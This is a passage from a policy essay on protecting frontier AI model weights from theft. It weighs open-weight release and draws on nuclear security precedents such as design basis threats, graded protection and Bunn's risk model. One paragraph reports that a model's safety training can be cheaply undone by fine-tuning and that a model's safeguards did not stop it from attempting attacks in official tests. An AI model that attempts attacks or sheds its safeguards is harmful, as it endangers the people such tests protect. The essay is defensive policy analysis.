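To distil a frontier model by itself, a criminal gang would still need a strong model to start from and the computing power to train it. The agencies say DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of distilled data, which makes the process look cheaper than it is. A gang can more easily wait for a company to distil a model and publish it.

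### What a few months' delay is worth

Suppose a company makes an equally capable model freely available L months after the developer finishes the original, and a group would otherwise have stolen the original after t months. Security then delays the group's access to the capability by L − t months. If t is greater than L, security makes no difference to that group, because it would have had the free model first. The criminal operations RAND describes can last several months, so t could often exceed L when L is short, unless the group is already inside the developer's systems when training ends.

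The table applies this to the earlier example of 20 lesser holders, each with a 0.5 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. It shows how much security reduces the chance of a catastrophe before the equally capable model comes out, assuming that all 20 would otherwise have stolen the weights.

| Time until an equal model is published | If they would have stolen it at once | If theft would have taken three months |
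|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 7 months | 5.7% | 3.3% |
| 1 year | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| 2 years | 18% | 16% |

After publication, the 20 groups are as dangerous as if they had stolen the model. A four-month delay therefore reduces their combined risk over ten years only from about 63 to 62 per cent.

Publication also gives the model to many people who would never have stolen it. At the earlier rate of one person in a million who would use it for mass destruction, the chance that 100,000 people who download it include at least one such person is nearly 10 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for the 20 gangs. Someone worried about how many people have the model should therefore worry more about a published equivalent than about 20 thefts.

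A short delay is more useful if defenders use it well. Four months may be enough to fix flaws in much of the important software, but a new vaccine or better controls on laboratory supplies could take years. The same delay could therefore help against hackers but do almost nothing against a biological weapon.

### Why some groups might wait longer

Companies that usually release their weights could make an exception for a model with a dangerous capability, so the capability might never be published. But every company able to build such a model would have to withhold it. If there are five such companies and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of withholding its model, the chance that all five do is only 33 per cent. A company may also release a model before realising what it can do.

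They could instead publish it with safeguards, but current ones are easy to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in official tests. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising, since a user can't unlock knowledge that the model never learned. The user could still supply the missing documents or train the model on them, though that takes more expertise than removing refusals. Such a model would lack a skill that the original has, so securing the original's weights would still help keep that skill from attackers.

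Hardware may delay poorer groups further. The largest published models need several expensive chips, and the companies that sell or rent those chips may have records of who uses them. But Gomes notes that people can already run compressed versions of many open-weight models on consumer machines, and that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years. A group that can't afford to run today's best open model may therefore only have to wait until a smaller one matches it.

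Governments could also forbid companies from publishing the most dangerous models. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide. A government can act fast against a closed model, but not against an open one whose weights people have already downloaded, so a rule for open models has to apply before release.

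Such a rule would also need support from both the United States and China, because criminals anywhere can download a model published in either country. There was little sign of this support in 2026. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration defended open-weight models even as it accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's work.

### Whether restricting open release would help

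The case for restricting open-weight models is that fewer people would have them. People without them could still use closed models through accounts, which developers can monitor and shut down. A restriction would not stop every determined group, but it would probably stop many people who would use a model only if it were free and easy to find.

Gomes thinks restrictions without a good alternative would mainly move people to channels that are harder to supervise, such as unofficial tools and providers outside Western regulation. He points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips, and to a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff used forbidden AI tools. He also thinks restrictions would be unfair. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and many others can't train their own models, so open weights are one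 of their few ways to build AI services that no foreign company can switch off. The sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's models gives these countries another reason to want such services.

The grey market for American models supports part of his argument. Lawfare describes intermediaries who make fake identity documents for banned Chinese users and travel to poor countries to recruit real people for identity checks. Their customers include professors, students and hobbyists as well as AI companies. The restriction has not ended demand, and it has created a business that distillers and criminals can also use.

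But this evidence of people evading restrictions doesn't show that restrictions leave the number of people who have the weights unchanged. A customer of a transfer station still doesn't have the weights, and loses access if the developer finds the account. Much existing use would also be no less visible under a ban on publication, because nobody monitors a person who runs a downloaded model at home. Gomes's objection is stronger for people who now use open models through cloud companies that keep records, because they might move to illegal copies or less careful providers.

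A restriction would therefore probably reduce the number of dangerous holders if it covered all the leading developers, even if some of the remaining holders were harder to find. It would probably do much less if it covered only American companies, since several of the best open models are Chinese.

Gomes would rather keep models open and put controls in the hardware. Chips could report what kind of work they are doing and limit large jobs that nobody has verified. This could catch a gang that runs a big model on new chips, but it would miss people who use older chips or small models. It would also require privacy safeguards, because the same reports could let a government monitor ordinary users.

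## Nuclear security as a precedent

Gomes thinks AI governance will need an international institution that does some of what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. Nuclear security is also a precedent for partial security, because governments have spent decades deciding which attackers a nuclear site must withstand and who should deal with the rest. No terrorist group has set off a nuclear bomb, though people disagree about how much of this is due to security.

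### A defence built for a specified attacker

Nuclear security starts from a written description of the likely attackers, called the design basis threat. It may specify how many there are, what weapons and training they have, and whether an employee is helping them. A government authority usually writes it, and the site's operator has to build and test defences against it. For American power reactors, it includes well-trained attackers with automatic weapons and explosives, vehicle bombs, cyberattacks and help from an insider. The exact numbers are secret, since attackers who knew them could bring more people.

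The IAEA added this idea to its recommendations in 1999, according to the Australian foreign ministry's *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*. The current edition, *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (INFCIRC/225/Rev.5, 2011), was the first to recommend protecting the digital systems that sites use for security and safety (Bunn, Holgate et al., *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*). The agency is revising it again (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026).

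RAND's classes of attacker serve a similar purpose for AI. But a reactor operator can't shorten its regulator's list of threats, while an AI developer chooses which of RAND's classes to prepare for. Anthropic, for example, could exclude more insiders from its standard by editing its own policy.

The IAEA also recommends stronger protection for material that would be more useful in a bomb, an approach called graded protection. The table gives its thresholds for the main materials before they have been in a reactor. The uranium amounts refer to uranium-235, the form that enrichment concentrates.

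| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |

Category III material belongs in an area with limited access, and Category II material needs a monitored perimeter as well. Category I material goes in an inner area inside that perimeter and is kept in a strongroom when nobody is using it. Staff in the inner area work under constant observation, for instance in pairs.

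Anthropic's policy similarly requires more protection for models with more dangerous abilities. But tests of those abilities often leave a lot of doubt, unlike weighing plutonium.

### Whether the guards arrive in time

Fences and doors only slow intruders down, so guards have to arrive before the intruders finish. In a worked example from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American research centre, intruders need 130 seconds to steal material and guards need 50 seconds to respond. The intruders take 30 seconds to cross the site's perimeter, 25 to get through the building's door and another 25 to get into the storage room. They need the remaining 50 seconds to open the containers, gather the material and escape, so an alarm raised after they enter the storage room comes too late.

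The standard calculation multiplies two probabilities:

effectiveness = chance of interrupting the attackers × chance of then defeating them

*Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a chapter from an international training course, explains that analysts calculate the chance of detecting the attackers in the design basis threat in time, and the chance that the guards then defeat them. Suppose sensors at the perimeter, the building's door and the storage room each have an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting the attackers in time. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. If the guards win 80 per cent of the fights that follow, the site's effectiveness is 0.875 × 0.8, or 70 per cent. Better guards could raise that to 87.5 per cent at most. A stronger storage-room wall would give the guards more time after the first alarm, but an obstacle outside the first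 sensor wouldn't, because the guards wouldn't yet know about the attack.

Limits on outgoing data give an AI developer time in the same way. The developer has to notice the transfer and cut the connection before the copying finishes. Cutting the connection works as well against a hundred hackers as against one, provided that the developer still controls the equipment. The chance of stopping a thief after noticing them could therefore be close to 100 per cent, so most of the effort should go into detection and delay.

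### Who defends a reactor against an enemy state

The closest legal parallel to partial security is section 50.13 of the US nuclear regulations, issued by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) does not require an applicant to design a reactor specifically to withstand attack by an enemy of the country, "whether a foreign government or other person". Its *Attacks and destructive acts* (2007) applies the same rule to newer kinds of licence and to standard reactor designs.

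The rule arose from a dispute over two reactors south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a local man, objected that their design did not protect them from an attack from Cuba. The rule doesn't specify who should defend reactors against such attacks, but the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors at the time, explained that protecting the country from hostile acts was the job of its armed forces and security agencies. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968.

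Operators still have to defend against the attackers in the design basis threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* explains that the NRC sets security requirements by assessing a plant's weaknesses and the consequences of an attack. The report adds that the strictness of these requirements has been a significant issue in Congress, especially since the September 2001 attacks. In 2007, the NRC decided not to add deliberate airliner crashes to the design basis threat, and left active defence against them to the military and other agencies.

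A developer that stops at SL3 leaves a similar gap, but it is much less clear that the government has agreed to fill it. The United States has an air force to defend its reactors, and an enemy that attacked one could expect retaliation, but Gekker and colleagues found no clear American commitments about how to respond to model theft.

The rule is also about attacks on reactors, whose fuel is usually not enriched enough for a bomb. The United States keeps its nuclear weapons, and nearly all its weapons-usable material, at government-owned sites with far heavier protection. The exceptions are two commercial fuel plants that handle highly enriched uranium, which face stricter rules than power reactors. The precedent therefore supports asking private companies to stop only weaker attackers when the government actually defends against stronger ones, or when what the companies hold is less dangerous.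 For a model as dangerous as weapons material, nuclear practice is closer to Nevo's proposal for government-owned facilities.

### Thefts, break-ins and spending

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left large stocks of nuclear material poorly secured. After one theft, a Russian military prosecutor concluded that "potatoes were guarded better" (Matthew Bunn, *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, 2006). That year, the US Congress approved up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, under a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The United States later paid for fences, detectors and better record-keeping at Russian sites. In 1994, it flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, roughly 100 times the Category I threshold.

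President Obama wanted to secure all vulnerable nuclear material in the world within four years (Bunn, 2009, *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism*). Russia ended most of its cooperation with the United States on nuclear security at the end of 2014.

The IAEA's database lists 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 359 of them, nearly 8 per cent, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. Another 68 per cent probably were not, and the intent behind the remaining 24 per cent is unclear.

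The IAEA's database of trafficking incidents includes 730 thefts or attempted thefts, almost 55 per cent of them during transport, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reports 4243 nuclear trafficking incidents since 1993*. The authorities have not recovered the material in more than 59 per cent of the transport cases. These figures overstate the danger of a nuclear bomb, because most of the incidents involve radioactive material that can't be used to make one. The article also describes a decline in incidents involving uranium, plutonium and thorium.

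A 2007 attack on Pelindaba, a South African research centre that stored weapons-grade uranium, shows how a well-funded site can fail. That November, four armed men got through the electrified fence, spent about 45 minutes inside and shot a worker in the emergency control centre. Guards exchanged fire with a second group elsewhere on the site. Neither group took any uranium, and the authorities have never publicly established who the attackers were or what they wanted.

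In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. They painted slogans on the outside of a $549 million building that stores highly enriched uranium. The Energy Department's inspector general found that a critical camera had been broken for about six months and that frequent false alarms had made guards slow to react. Some guards heard the activists hammering on the wall and assumed they were maintenance workers. The activists did not get into the building, so the break-in didn't test its inner defences. But the outer defences should easily have stopped the activists, who would count as OC1 attackers.

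In the early 2020s, the United States budgeted roughly $800 million to $1 billion a year to protect its nuclear weapons laboratories and factories. That system included Y-12, where broken security cameras had gone unrepaired, so a large budget does not guarantee that basic equipment is maintained.

### Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism

Bunn wanted to know which measures would most reduce the risk of nuclear terrorism. He assumes that a few capable groups each occasionally try to get a bomb or the material for one, and that each attempt follows one of four routes. The table gives the values he uses in his main example. He considers them plausible but very uncertain.

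| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Contribution to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with an insider's help | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

A group that makes an attempt therefore has a 20 per cent chance of getting the material. If it succeeds, it has a 40 per cent chance of making a working bomb, and then a 70 per cent chance of delivering the bomb and setting it off. Multiplying the three gives a 5.6 per cent chance that an attempt ends in a nuclear explosion. Bunn assumes two groups, each with a 30 per cent chance of making an attempt in any year, or 0.6 attempts a year on average. The yearly risk is then 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or about 3.4 per cent, and the ten-year risk is 29 per cent. At the time, other informed estimates of the ten-year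 risk ranged from 1 to 50 per cent.

He also calculates that if better security halved the chance that a theft succeeds, cut the chance of a successful black-market purchase by 40 per cent, and discouraged a fifth of attempts, the ten-year risk would fall from 29 to 14 per cent. Imperfect security is very valuable in this example because, besides stopping some thefts, it deters attempts and makes illegal purchases harder.

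Unlike the formula for holders, Bunn's model calculates risk from the number of theft attempts, not directly from the number of sites. Thieves prefer badly protected sites and are more likely to succeed there, so the weakest sites account for most of the risk.

Suppose a group can choose among ten sites, and a theft has a 30 per cent chance of success at one and 3 per cent at each of the others. If the group picks the weakest, making the other nine impregnable does not reduce the risk, while raising the weakest to the standard of the rest cuts it tenfold. Even if the group picks at random, more than half its overall chance of success comes from the one weak site. Bunn therefore favours improving security at the most vulnerable sites, or removing the material from them. With fewer sites to protect, a government can also protect each one better.

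He warns that attackers may respond to better security by recruiting more people, buying better weapons or planning more carefully. Some countries also face stronger attackers than others, so a fence that is adequate in Canada may be useless in Pakistan.

### Whether security deserves the credit

The political scientist John Mueller doubts that terrorists came close enough for security to matter much. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), he lists 20 obstacles that a group would have to overcome, from finding trustworthy accomplices to setting off the bomb. A group with a 50 per cent chance of overcoming each obstacle would have about a one in a million chance of overcoming all 20. If its chance at each were one in three, its overall chance would be about one in 3.5 billion. Mueller also notes that, judging by a computer captured in Afghanistan, al-Qaeda had budgeted only $2,000 to $4,000 for research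 on weapons of mass destruction, mostly crude chemical ones. In *Nuclear Terrorism*, a review of two books on the subject, Moore also asks whether people have exaggerated the threat.

Multiplying many probabilities can make almost any plan look very unlikely to succeed. If a group had a 90 per cent chance at each of 20 steps, its overall chance would be 12 per cent. The steps also aren't independent, because a group with money and skilled people would do better at most of them. Bunn quotes a 1977 US government study that found a small group with the necessary material could potentially make a crude bomb using only modest machine-shop facilities. A scenario cited in Bunn's *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2008) involves 19 people working for about a year.

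Bunn accepts much of what the sceptics say about the past. In 2006, he thought that only one or two groups were both interested and capable, and that there had probably been none before the late 1980s. He knew of three to six attempts to acquire nuclear weapons or material in the previous 15 years, and of no confirmed terrorist raid on a nuclear site that was clearly meant to steal either. Some research reactors with highly enriched uranium had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence, and he was puzzled that terrorists had not raided them. The absence of raids is some of the best evidence for the sceptics, because security that poor can't explain it.

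The absence of an attack doesn't settle the dispute. If Bunn's example had remained accurate for the 20 years after 2006, the chance of no attack would still have been 50 per cent, while on Mueller's odds no attack was almost certain. The absence of an attack therefore favours Mueller over Bunn's original figures by only about two to one. Bunn would also have expected the risk to fall as countries improved their security.

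AI developers may be able to learn more quickly than nuclear facilities whether their security works, because criminals probe company networks far more often than terrorists try to get nuclear material. Developers could compare how many attackers tried and how far each one got, but they would have to share their records of these attacks, including embarrassing ones.

### Where the comparison with model weights fails

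An inspector can detect the theft of five kilograms of uranium by measuring the stock, although insiders at a large processing plant may be able to take small amounts unnoticed. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer has to detect the copying itself.

Stolen uranium can also run out. Twenty groups that each want a bomb need 20 batches of material, but one theft of model weights can supply all 20 groups, because the thief can copy the weights with almost no effort. A single security failure therefore matters more for weights than for uranium, unless the thief keeps the weights secret.

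Hackers can also attack from another country without risking being shot. If that made attempts 100 times as common as in Bunn's example, there would be 60 a year. If each still had a 5.6 per cent chance of leading to disaster, the yearly risk would be about 97 per cent. To bring it back to 3.4 per cent, defenders would have to cut the chance per attempt to about 0.06 per cent. Nuclear security can tolerate a higher chance of failure per attempt partly because there are so few attempts.

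Developers also use their weights constantly, while nuclear weapons mostly sit in storage. Brundage replies that weapons have to be ready for use too, and points to the private keys behind secure websites as secrets that billions of people rely on. The most important of these keys usually stay offline and authorise other keys for daily use. A small key is easier to keep offline than terabytes of weights that a computer needs for every answer. Still, the example supports isolating the most sensitive models and using weaker ones to serve the public.

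The nuclear precedent is weakest on how long security keeps the capability scarce. A terrorist group can't make highly enriched uranium, and even a state needs large, specialised facilities that others may detect. Securing uranium can therefore be useful for decades, while securing a model may be useful for only a few months before an equally good one is free to download. An agency modelled on the IAEA could count chips and inspect data centres, but it couldn't count every copy of a model.

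### What still applies

A thief who wants a frontier model can choose among developers whose best models are nearly equal, so the developer with the worst security may determine how hard the theft is. Likewise, the least protected copy within a company may determine how hard its model is to steal. Before improving its best defences, a developer should delete copies it doesn't need and bring the rest up to a common standard. Deleting copies is even easier than consolidating uranium, which requires aircraft and armed guards.

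Past thefts during transport suggest taking particular care when weights move between data centres or go to a customer. Bunn also recommends that police pose as buyers and sellers of nuclear material, which makes real criminals afraid to trade. That could work well for stolen weights, which are already hard to sell.

The NRC also stages a mock attack at each American nuclear power plant at least every three years, with a trained team playing the attackers described in the design basis threat. An outside body could test AI developers in the same way, giving its team the people, time and budget that RAND assigns to OC3 attackers. It would have to run the tests more often, because AI may change such a team's abilities within months.

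The United States paid to protect Russian uranium because a theft there could have endangered Americans. For the same reason, a government might do more good by helping a smaller AI company reach SL3 than by helping a leading one go from SL3 to SL4, provided the smaller company's model is nearly as capable. Competitors may resist sharing details of their defences, and cooperation between the United States and China would be even harder. But the United States and Russia, each with thousands of nuclear weapons, worked together on security for more than 20 years.
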